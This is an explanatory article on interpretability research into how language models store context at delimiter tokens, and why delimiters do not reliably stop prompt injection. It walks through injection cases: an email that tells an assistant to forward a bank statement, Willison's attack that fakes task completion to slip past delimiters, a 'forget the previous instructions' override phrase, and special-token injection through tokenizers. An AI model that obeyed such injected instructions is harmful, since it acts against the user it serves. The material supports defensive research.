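# Delimiter tokens as computational hubs and the limits of delimiter-based defenses against prompt injection

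## What are delimiters, and why are they used against prompt injection?

A delimiter, or separator, is any token or string that marks where one stretch of text ends and another begins. Examples include commas, quotation marks, XML tags and the hidden codes that open a user's turn in a chat program. Delimiters matter to the security of large language models because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any web pages, emails or files the request brings in as a single stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that the model should treat as data, and the model follows them. Developers commonly put delimiters around untrusted text to prevent this.

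Whether delimiters can do that job depends partly on how the model processes them. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computation of neural networks, have reported evidence that separators gather information from the surrounding text and that later computation uses it. A token with this function is a hub, which is different from a barrier that keeps pieces of text apart.

### How a language model processes text

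Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each number into a vector, a list of up to several thousand values, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. The hidden state of a comma encodes little more than the token's identity in the earliest layers, but in later layers it may encode a good deal about the sentence before it.

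Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. For each token *i*, a layer computes a query vector *q*, and for each token *j* a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, all of them learned functions of the hidden states. The attention weight from token *i* to token *j* is

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where *d* is the length of the key vector. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ a(i, j) v_j, to the hidden state of token *i*, after one more learned transformation. The weights for each token are positive and sum to one. A layer runs many of these calculations side by side, and each of them is an attention head.

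The condition m ≤ i means that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Chat models learn by predicting the next token, and a model that could look ahead during training would copy the token it was supposed to predict. An opening marker comes before the text it introduces, so its hidden state is the same whatever that text contains. A closing marker comes after the text and can draw on all of it. The tokens between the markers can draw on the opening marker but not the closing one. The model computes each new token from the top-layer hidden state of the last token in the sequence, so a distinction between instructions and data can affect the reply only if it reaches that last token.

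### Four kinds of delimiter

Natural punctuation includes periods, commas and line breaks, which people don't add for security. It appears billions of times in a model's training text, and the model learns what tends to come before and after it.

Plain-text markers are strings that a developer picks, such as triple backticks, triple quotation marks or XML tags. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) gives an example in which the developer puts double angle brackets around a document and tells the model never to obey instructions between them. The model learns what such a marker means from that explanation and from the code and web pages in its training data. Anyone can type the same characters, including the document's author.

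A reserved token is a vocabulary entry with its own number that ordinary text should never produce. One vocabulary file at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reserves ten such entries, numbered 200019 to 200028, including one for the user (200021) and one for the system (200022). These numbers have no meaning to a model until it is trained on them. According to Microsoft's documentation, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that separate the parts of the prompt.

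Role tags mark the text that follows as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. They are part of the chat template, the fixed pattern of special tokens and role names that wraps every message. According to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, language models have no built-in handling for roles, so software inserts control tokens between messages to indicate them. The choice of tokens is a convention. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two chat models built from the same base model that use different markers, and warns that using the wrong markers makes performance much worse.

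The last two kinds overlap, since role tags usually contain reserved tokens. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lays out a Llama 3 prompt position by position. The prompt starts with a start-of-text token at position 0, followed by a reserved token that opens the header at position 1, the word "system" at position 2, and a reserved token that closes the header at position 3. The developer's instruction begins at position 4. "System" is an ordinary word, and the reserved tokens on either side make it a role tag.

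A tag's reserved token and the same characters read as ordinary text are therefore different inputs to a model. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) gives an example from Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini. The reserved token for the assistant's role is the single number 32001, while the same characters become six other tokens when the tokenizer treats them as ordinary text. Many tokenizers, however, convert any matching string into the reserved token, even when it comes from a stranger's document. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose warning Willison reports, compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Hugging Face's software has had a setting that prevents the conversion since August 2023.

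Correct tokenization ensures that a delimiter tag and six ordinary tokens that spell it out have different token IDs. The model may still respond to them similarly, because the ordinary tokens may produce hidden states similar to those of the tag itself.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a web page, email or file that someone else's assistant reads. The user is a bystander or the victim, and the instructions run with the user's access rights. Hines and colleagues point out that the wording may be harmless in itself, since a request to transfer fifty dollars is routine from the account holder but an attack when it comes from a document.

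Definitions of prompt injection vary. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the user's text impersonates a role with more authority, for instance by imitating a system prompt.

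The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Experiments define success differently, so their rates can measure different dangers. Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents with instructions to reply with a single keyword, and counted the replies that complied. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent with access to a computer's command line, and counted a success when the agent uploaded a secret file. Small samples also leave uncertainty. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. And a rate from a fixed list of attacks may be a poor guide to how the defense performs against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense.

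### An example: the email assistant

Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarize the latest email in an inbox. The email announces a delivery, and it also contains a sentence that tells the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. The model receives these parts in this order:

| Part | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-of-text token and system role tag | Chat template |
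| 2 | Instructions: help with email, and treat text between the markers as data | Developer |
| 3 | End-of-message token | Chat template |
| 4 | User role tag | Chat template |
| 5 | Request for a summary of the latest email | User |
| 6 | End-of-message token | Chat template |
| 7 | Tool role tag | Chat template |
| 8 | Opening marker in plain text | Developer's software |
| 9 | News that a delivery will arrive on Thursday | Attacker |
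| 10 | Instruction to forward the bank statement | Attacker |
| 11 | Closing marker in plain text | Developer's software |
| 12 | End-of-message token | Chat template |
| 13 | Assistant role tag, after which the reply begins | Chat template |

A correct reply reports the delivery and forwards nothing. It might also warn the user about the sentence in part 10.

All four kinds of delimiter occur here. The harmless part 9 and the harmful part 10 are separated only by natural punctuation, a period that the attacker typed. The tokens of part 10 can attend to the tool role tag and the opening marker, so the model can represent them as quoted material from a tool. The closing marker can attend to both the user's request and the attacker's instruction. The last token of part 13, from which the model computes the first word of the reply, can attend to all of these directly.

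### The case for delimiters and Willison's objection

OpenAI at first saw role tags as a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". It wrote this in its 2023 description of Chat Markup Language, the template behind the early ChatGPT models, which tells the model where each piece of text comes from. The description survives in a copy that edwardzjl (2023) posted as *openai's chat markup language*. In the same document, OpenAI warned that users could inject special tokens if a prompt was assembled as one raw string.

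In a 2023 video course made in partnership with OpenAI, Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng taught developers to put plain-text delimiters around text that a model should summarize. Notes on the course at hamel.dev list this as the first tactic for writing clear prompts. Fulford and Ng said delimiters could also help against prompt injection. Their example text contained an order to forget the previous instructions and write a poem about pandas. They explained that with delimiters around the text, the model "kind of knows" that it should summarize the order.

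Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, tried the example and found that it appeared to work. Willison then described the obvious attack, in which the untrusted text includes the closing delimiter and continues as if it were outside. A developer can block that by stripping delimiters from the input or generating random ones for each request, so Willison built a demonstration that left both delimiters intact and in place. The untrusted text contained a remark about owls, then a line that looked like the finished summary, then a request for a poem about a panda. This made the assigned task look complete, so the model wrote the poem.

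Willison's explanation was that a model's input is a list of integers. Any difference between instructions and data, or between text inside and outside delimiters, is "flattened down to that sequence of integers", and an attacker can try an effectively unlimited number of sequences. In computer security terms, according to a passage that Willison (2025) posted, language models have no mechanism to mark a token's privileges.

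This is right about the input format, but it does not settle what a model can learn to do with that input. A spreadsheet file is also a sequence of integers, and a spreadsheet program reliably keeps formulas apart from text because its code always treats certain values as boundaries. A language model instead relies on learned weights, which may treat a delimiter as a boundary almost always, or only when the surrounding text resembles the training data. The owl demonstration shows that the boundary failed on one model in May 2023, but finding out how often it fails, and on which models, requires measurement.

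Developers still use delimiters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. It strongly advises developers to put untrusted data in specially marked blocks where available, and otherwise in YAML, JSON or XML. Without such formatting, it warns, it may be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish injected instructions from the developer's. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide also recommends XML tags, but only to make the parts of a prompt clear. Other methods try to separate instructions from data more reliably. Spotlighting, proposed by Hines and colleagues, marks or transforms the untrusted text itself. StruQ trains a model on reserved delimiters, and the instruction hierarchy trains it to rank roles, which OpenAI orders as system, developer, user, tool.

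### Four kinds of evidence

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to collect, since the model computes them anyway. They show how strongly a head attends to each earlier token, but not what the head reads from it, because a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value vector. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. The weights must also sum to one, so a head attends to some tokens even when none are useful. A token that receives much attention but contributes little content is called an attention sink. Heavy attention to a comma is therefore consistent with the comma being either a hub or a sink.

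A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a token's role, from a model's hidden states. If it succeeds on new text, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the property, but the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something else. If it fails, the information may still be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot extract. Ye and colleagues point out that in ordinary chat data, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe for roles could learn the style and ignore the tag. They therefore took passages of web text that were not instructions and wrapped each one in five different role tags. Because the wording stayed the same, the probe could learn to distinguish the roles only from the tags.

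In an ablation, researchers remove part of a model's computation, for example by replacing a hidden state with zeros or with its average over many texts, and observe what breaks. If the output changes, something in that hidden state mattered, but the experiment does not show what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a single activation carries many facts at once, such as the sentence's language and subject, and ablation destroys all of them. Ablation can also push the model into states that never occur in normal use, so the damage may come from the intervention itself rather than the lost information. Ablation can understate importance too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the removed effect.

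Activation patching is more selective, because it copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with one prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. Researchers run the first prompt and save its hidden states, then run the second with one state replaced by the corresponding saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that state was enough to carry the difference. In the email example, a researcher could run the prompt once with the attacker's sentence and once with a harmless sentence of the same length, copying the closing marker's hidden state from the first run into the second. If the model then became more likely to forward the bank statement, the marker's state must have carried some of the instruction.

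Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of the copy determines what a patching experiment tests. Restoring a behavior tests whether a state is sufficient, while disrupting it tests whether the state is necessary. Restoring one component does nothing if the model also needs another, and disrupting one does nothing if another is enough by itself. *PatchLens* therefore goes too far when it infers from an unchanged output that the information lay elsewhere, because the state may have held part of what the model needed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists several ways to corrupt the states for these experiments, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and of metric can change the conclusion. A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompts in the experiment.

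### Contents, use and enforcement

Three questions about a delimiter are easy to confuse: what its hidden state contains, whether the model uses those contents, and whether the delimiter enforces a boundary. In part 11 of the email example, the closing marker's hidden state might contain the gist of the email, a trace of the attacker's instruction, or a record that the text came from a tool. Researchers can use probes to look for each of these, and ablation and patching to test whether any of them affects the reply. For example, the model might use the gist to write its summary without using the record of where the text came from.

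Enforcement means that the marker keeps the instruction in part 10 from controlling the reply, even when the attacker knows the marker is there. To test this, researchers have to attack the model both with and without the marker. A low success rate with the marker is not enough to show enforcement, because the model may have learned to recognize common attacks. Ye and colleagues contrast this memorization with correctly perceiving where text comes from, and only the latter should carry over to new kinds of attack. Heavy use of a marker also doesn't imply protection, because a closing marker that gathers information from the whole email and passes it to the reply may pass on the attacker's instruction too.

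## Do separators store the text that comes before them?

Experiments on open models suggest that separators hold information about the text before them, and that models often use it. Most of this research tests a two-step account. First, the model collects information about a stretch of text in the tokens near its end. Then, when processing later tokens, it uses that information instead of going back to the original words. The evidence is good for some models and tasks, but separators seem to matter much less in other models.

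### Label words as anchors

The gather-then-read account comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. A prompt for classifying movie reviews might contain a positive review and a negative one, each followed by "Sentiment:" and the correct label, and then a new review for the model to label. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that in the early layers each label gathers information from the example before it, and that in the later layers the last token of the prompt draws that information from the labels.

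Wang and colleagues tested the first step by stopping the labels from attending to any earlier text, in either the first five layers or the last five. They used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Blocking the labels in the first five layers changed the models' output considerably, while blocking them in the last five hardly changed it. Blocking randomly chosen other words also had little effect. This timing fits the account, since a label that has already gathered its information no longer needs the earlier text. The evidence for the second step is only correlational. In the later layers, the last token's attention to each label predicted which label the model would choose, with a score near 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

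Wang and colleagues ran a model once on labeled examples and saved only the hidden states of the labels and of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". When GPT-J classified new items using these saved states, it averaged 55.6% accuracy over four tasks, compared with 56.8% when it had the full examples. When it had only the text of the labels and formatting words, it averaged 40.8%, so the saved states must have held information from the discarded text.

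However, the labels were not the only tokens that held it. The labels' saved states failed without those of the formatting words, because the model then predicted common words such as "the" instead of a label. Wang and colleagues also replaced the labels' states with those of randomly chosen words from the examples. These random choices averaged 31.5%, but the best of 20 reached 52.3%, only about three points below the labels.

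### Template tokens, stopwords and content

A label has its own meaning, so it is not a pure separator. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the rest of the prompt in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. They sorted the tokens of the solved examples into three classes. Template tokens are the fixed frame around each example, such as "Article:", "Answer:" and the line breaks. Stopwords are punctuation and function words such as conjunctions. Content tokens are the remaining words of the article or review.

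Their definition of a performance-critical token combines sufficiency and necessity. Let H_P be the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt's examples and instruction, and let Acc(M, D, H) be the accuracy of model M on dataset D when the new item can attend only to the states in H. A set of states H* is performance-critical if

Acc(M, D, H*) ≫ Acc(M, D, ∅) and Acc(M, D, H_P) ≫ Acc(M, D, H_P − H*)

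The first condition means that access to H* alone helps a lot, and the second means that losing access to H* hurts a lot. The definition sets no threshold for how large the difference must be.

In the main experiment, Bai and colleagues let the model process the whole prompt normally, with four solved examples, then masked attention so that the new item could attend to only some classes of token. Llama 2 7B averaged 36.0% accuracy over six classification tasks with no examples. Access to the content tokens added 1.9 points, access to the stopwords 23.4, and access to the template tokens 31.3. In Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, access to content tokens alone put accuracy 14.1 and 10.0 points below the no-example score. The necessity test gave similar results. Llama 2 7B scored 70.7% with everything visible, and lost 3.8 points without the content tokens but 32.8 without the template tokens.

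The label tokens stayed visible in every condition because Wang and colleagues had already shown that they matter. Each of these gains therefore includes whatever the labels contributed, so the differences between the classes are more informative than the gains themselves.

The word "Answer:" is the same in every example, so its text says nothing about a particular article. To test whether its hidden state does, Bai and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they deleted the content tokens before the model processed the prompt, so no information could flow from them into the remaining tokens. The first experiment had allowed that flow and only masked the content tokens from the new item. If the template tokens and stopwords had gathered nothing from the content, the two experiments should have given about the same accuracy. Deletion lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 17.9 points more than masking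 did, in four models with 3 to 33 billion parameters.

Part of that difference may arise because a prompt made of labels and stray punctuation looks unlike anything in a model's training data. The results also suggest that template tokens do more than store content. Llama 33B scored 54.6% with no examples, 70.4% with the content deleted and 80.1% with it masked, so 15.8 of the 25.5 points it gained did not depend on the content of the examples. Those points probably came from the labels and the format, which show what an answer should look like. When Llama 2 7B had access only to content tokens and labels, it scored 0.9% on a task with four categories. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model apparently failed to name any of the categories.

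The wording of the template matters too. When Bai and colleagues replaced the template words with the same pair of random strings in every example, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2% for Llama 33B and from 74.8% to 15.5% for Llama 7B. It fell further, to 64.2% and 11.6%, when the strings also differed from one example to the next. Coming after a piece of text is therefore not enough to make a token a good hub. It also helps if the token has a relevant meaning and is repeated across examples.

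### Reconstructing the earlier text from a single token

A more direct way to find out what a separator contains is to try to recover the earlier text from it. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, took the hidden states of a single token *i* from all *L* layers of a model and combined them into one vector:

e_i = g(f(h_i^1, h_i^2, …, h_i^L))

Here *f* is a learned weighting of the layers and *g* is a small neural network. They gave this vector to a second copy of the model and trained it to reproduce the text before the token. The token's score is the copy's error on the true text:

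C_i = −log P(w_1, …, w_{i−1} | e_i)

A low score means the copy assigned a high probability to the actual preceding text, so the token's states must have held a lot of information about that text.

On passages from Wikipedia, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the best (lowest) scores, and prepositions also did well. Nouns and adjectives had the worst. The ranking held in the OPT, Phi and Llama model families. A comma has little meaning of its own, so its hidden state may have more room for context than a noun's, which also has to represent the noun. The original model may not use all the information that a probe recovers.

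To test whether the tokens matter in practice, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted them from the inputs of two benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and BABILong scatters the relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text from books. Deleting all punctuation lowered four models' scores by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, and by 2.9 to 5.1 on BABILong. Deleting stopwords, here meaning function words but not punctuation, lowered scores by 3.0 to 6.5 points on MMLU and 4.0 to 8.6 on BABILong.

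These losses are hard to interpret. Text without punctuation is unusual and can be ambiguous, so a model may do worse on it even if punctuation stores nothing. Razzhigaev and colleagues addressed the ambiguity by having OpenAI's GPT-4o delete only the stopwords and punctuation that it judged unnecessary to the meaning. Accuracy still fell, by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong, but the text remained unusual. A small loss is also inconclusive, because a model can gather the same information at other tokens when the commas are gone. The MMLU result therefore does not show that commas hold little when they are present.

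### Changing what a comma holds

Researchers can avoid these problems by leaving the text intact and changing only the comma's internal state. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They found that models represent sentiment largely along a single direction in their hidden states, with positive text toward one end and negative text toward the other. Commas and periods have no sentiment of their own, so any difference between their hidden states along this direction must come from earlier text.

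Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict how one of them feels, and the researchers measured the gap between its scores for "excited" and "nervous". They then swapped in what attention heads would read from a story with the opposite preferences, while holding the attention weights fixed. Doing this for the phrases about parties, commas included, reduced the gap by 75%. Swapping only the words reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%. The commas thus mattered about as much as all the words before them.

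The model's reliance on punctuation also grew with distance. When the question followed soon after the preferences, changing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens inserted after each preference, the ratio rose to 1.15. This fits the larger losses that Razzhigaev and colleagues later found on BABILong, where facts may be thousands of tokens away from the question.

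The effect also appeared in real movie reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing it from the commas alone lowered accuracy to 82%, so the commas accounted for nearly half of the loss. Removing random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy fell to 81% in a separate test that replaced each comma's hidden state with the average across commas.

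This is the clearest evidence that a model uses information stored at natural punctuation. But sentiment is very simple content, and a comma could record that a review is negative without storing anything as detailed as an instruction to forward a bank statement.

### Discarding everything except the separators

If separators hold enough of the preceding text, a model should be able to work without the rest. As a model reads, it saves the key and value vectors of every earlier token in a store called the key-value cache, which takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SepLLM*, reduced the cache by limiting what each token can attend to. Token *i* can attend to an earlier token *j* only if at least one of these conditions holds:

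- *j* is one of the first few tokens of the input. Models attend to these so strongly, as attention sinks, that removing them does damage.
- *j* is a separator. Chen and colleagues used nine kinds, including commas, periods and line breaks.
- *j* is among the *n* tokens just before *i*.

Their illustration uses the string "ABC,DE.FG" followed by a line break, with each character standing for one token. Suppose that the model keeps one initial token and that *n* is 2. When it reaches G, the earlier tokens have the following status:

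| Token | A | B | C | , | D | E | . | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available to G | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reason | Initial | | | Separator | | | Separator, nearby | Nearby |

G cannot attend to B or C, but the comma can attend to both, and the period can attend to D, E and the comma. Information about B and C can therefore still reach G if the comma has stored it. It can also travel through neighboring tokens, since F can attend to E and pass information on.

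Chen and colleagues first applied this mask to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training. They tested it on grade-school math problems with eight worked examples in the prompt, and on MMLU with five. For comparison, they tried keeping every fourth token instead of the separators, and they tried StreamingLLM, which keeps only the initial tokens and the most recent ones.

| Tokens kept | Math accuracy | Cache used (math) | MMLU accuracy | Cache used (MMLU) |
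|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.8% | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
| Initial, separators, nearest 256 | 77.2% | 47.4% | 64.7% | 44.6% |
| Initial, every fourth, nearest 256 | 72.7% | 49.1% | 62.9% | 53.3% |
| Initial, nearest 380 | 70.9% | 47.5% | 63.4% | 52.5% |

The most useful comparison is with keeping every fourth token. That method kept slightly more of the cache and spread the kept tokens evenly over the text, but it lost about five points on the math problems, whereas keeping the separators lost less than one. Accuracy also depended on the choice of separators. It was 76.7% with four common kinds instead of nine and 70.7% with only two, although the cache was almost the same size.

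However, a math problem of this type and its solution usually fit within the nearest 256 tokens, so the separators mostly replaced the worked examples, not the problem itself. Keeping separators works well, but so do three other methods, which use attention scores to choose the important tokens and reached 75.8% to 76.5% with the same amount of cache.

The needle-in-a-haystack test is a more direct test of whether separators store detail, because the model must find one specific sentence, the needle, in a long text. SepLLM found it in most cases, but StreamingLLM did not. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that separators preserve the needle's content after the model discards the needle's other tokens. In their Llama test, however, the first two and last two layers kept full attention. The needle's own words were still available in those layers, so the model may not have retrieved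 the sentence from the separators alone.

Chen and colleagues also trained models with the mask in place, which forces the model to put whatever it needs from distant text into the separators. A model with 160 million parameters, trained from scratch on about 300 billion tokens, needed 28% less computation than an ordinary model to reach the same training loss. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it scored 29.0% with 64 neighboring tokens and 33.2% with 128, compared with 33.3% for the ordinary model. They also fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B with the mask for 500 steps. It scored 56.0% on the math problems with less than half the cache, compared with 54.4% for the original model with the full cache. These results show that separators can serve as storage when a model has no alternative, but only the results without training show what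 an ordinary model already does.

### Why the end of a segment suits a summary

The main reason is that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a sentence is the first that can draw on all of it. The meaning is also more settled by then, because the sentence has no words left that could reverse it or add a condition. Later tokens can then get the gist from that one token instead of combining many words again.

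Training for next-token prediction may also encourage models to store preceding text at separators. Predicting the first word after a period depends more on what the whole sentence was about than predicting "York" after "New", which depends mostly on nearby words. Representing the sentence at the period would therefore help the model predict the next word.

Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation based on frequency. Separators are among the most common tokens in any text, so a model has to predict them often and in every kind of context. Chen and colleagues argue that this produces high attention between separators and other tokens, which leads separators to absorb information. Their argument gives a possible reason but no experimental evidence.

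These reasons all apply to any token in the right position, whoever wrote it. In the email example, the period after the attacker's sentence is the first token that can attend to the complete instruction. The developer's closing marker can then attend to that period as well as to the words of the instruction.

However, *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation* (Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can learn to place boundaries from local patterns without a better grasp of the text between them. Zhou and colleagues trained three models with under a billion parameters to restore missing punctuation, and the models improved at this by 10 to 16 points. They then fine-tuned the models on 17 other tasks, such as finding names and working out who did what to whom. The punctuation training helped in only 9 of 51 comparisons, and only two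 of those gains were statistically significant. They did not examine what the punctuation tokens contained, so the result does not contradict the gather-then-read account.

### Differences between models

The main counterexample comes from *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned three models to answer short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with true, false or unknown. They then set the hidden states of all periods and question marks to zero, one layer at a time, to test whether they were necessary. They also zeroed everything except the periods and question marks to test whether these were sufficient.

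Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model (1.3 billion), and no layers in a Gemma model (2 billion). Punctuation was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers, but the model could evidently use information from other tokens when the punctuation was blank.

Even the GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. But these puzzles end with the question mark, and a model that computes its answer from the last token will need that token in its late layers whether or not separators have a special function. The periods, which are a fairer test, were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

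Chauhan and colleagues also used activation patching on the first period. They replaced its hidden state with the one from a different puzzle and checked whether the model then answered as if the first sentence had come from that puzzle. In DeepSeek, this happened about 20% of the time in most layers, but about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. In both models, swapping the words of the sentence stopped having this effect at around the same layer, as one would expect if the period had just gathered their content. In Gemma, swapping the period had a negligible effect.

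Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma differs because it has a longer context window than GPT-2, or because it learned partly by imitating a larger model. Neither explanation has much support yet, because the three models differ in many other ways and DeepSeek's context window is longer than Gemma's. The task may matter as well. Bai and colleagues repeated their masking experiment on a newer Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, using three classification tasks. The model averaged 18.0% accuracy with access to content tokens alone, compared with 80.4% for stopwords and 85.6% for template tokens. So at least one Gemma model does seem to rely on separators when it learns a task from examples.

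Results from larger models are also mixed. Chen and colleagues tested a version of SepLLM for very long texts, with a fixed maximum cache size. They measured prediction error using perplexity, where lower is better. In Llama-3-8B, keeping separators lowered perplexity to 33.4, from 37.9 with StreamingLLM. In Pythia-6.9B, perplexity fell only from 15.9 to 15.8, though SepLLM used a smaller cache on average. They report similar conclusions for Falcon-40B, the largest model they tried.

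More recent work uses separators to locate text rather than replace it. *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides long inputs into blocks of 16 tokens. For each block, it combines the average key vector of all the tokens with that of the punctuation alone. The model compares each new token with these averages, picks the most relevant blocks, and attends to every token in them. In Qwen3-8B, with inputs of 32,000 tokens and no extra training, this method found a sentence hidden in the input 68.0% of the time when the model could pick only one block. A method that used only the average of all tokens found it 64.6% of the time. With four blocks, the scores were 99.0% and 98.0%.

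Punctuation thus helped somewhat as an index to a block's contents, but the model still read the original words, so the experiment did not test whether punctuation could replace them. Qiu and colleagues think that including every punctuation mark adds considerable noise and that a selected subset would work better.

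## Could models attend to separators for another reason?

An attention head has to place its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and it might default to separators because they are common and mean little by themselves. According to this no-op ("no operation") account, heavy attention to a comma shows that the head is idle, not that the comma holds a summary. The account also explains why removing a separator can damage a model that stores nothing in it.

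### How a head can do nothing

Suppose that a head draws on a comma and two words, and that its value vectors contain only two numbers each:

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.90 | (0.01, 0) | (0.009, 0) |
| First word | 0.06 | (2, 1) | (0.12, 0.06) |
| Second word | 0.04 | (1, 3) | (0.04, 0.12) |
| Sum | 1.00 | | (0.169, 0.18) |

The comma gets 90% of the attention but contributes almost nothing to the output, and it leaves only 10% of the attention for the two words. Without the comma, the words would have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the output would be (1.6, 1.8), about ten times as large. Attending to the comma therefore lets the head write very little into the hidden state. If researchers deleted the comma, the head would write much more, and the model might fail even though the comma held no information.

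### The separator token in BERT

The no-op account first gained support from BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words and lets tokens attend in both directions. BERT's input has a reserved separator token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined BERT's 144 attention heads on text from Wikipedia. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators, compared with the less than 2% they would have received if attention were spread evenly.

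Clark and colleagues considered whether the separators were collecting information about each passage, and gave three reasons to doubt it. A separator that did this should attend broadly to the passage, but the separators gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. Heads with a known function also attended to the separator when that function did not apply. For example, in one head that linked direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, most words other than nouns attended to the separator. Finally, from layer 5 onward, small changes in attention to the separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

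Attention weights could not show how much the heads read from the separators. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of each token's contribution,

‖a(i, j) f(x_j)‖

where a(i, j) is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the token's value vector after the head's final transformation. Separators, periods and commas all received a lot of attention but generally contributed little. For the separator, weight and vector length tended to cancel out, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (−1 would mean that the most attended separators always had the shortest vectors).

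The correlation was only −0.25 for periods and commas, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the no-op account fits BERT's reserved separator much better than its punctuation. A head that attends strongly to a comma may still use information from it.

### Attention sinks

Similar behavior appears in the models behind chatbots, mostly at the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found it while trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book. In Llama-2-13B, perplexity rose to 5,158 once the first tokens dropped out. When the model kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model needed tokens at the start, but their content hardly mattered.

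Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. The first token is well placed to become a sink because every later token can attend to it, but it cannot be a hub because it has no earlier tokens to gather information from.

Sinks are very common. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In short texts, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink, and 91% still did when the input was random tokens.

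### Massive activations

Some delimiters behave much like the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in a model's hidden states can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. These massive activations always appeared at the same two positions in the hidden-state vector, and only on the first token and the first period or line break. In later layers, attention concentrated on these tokens.

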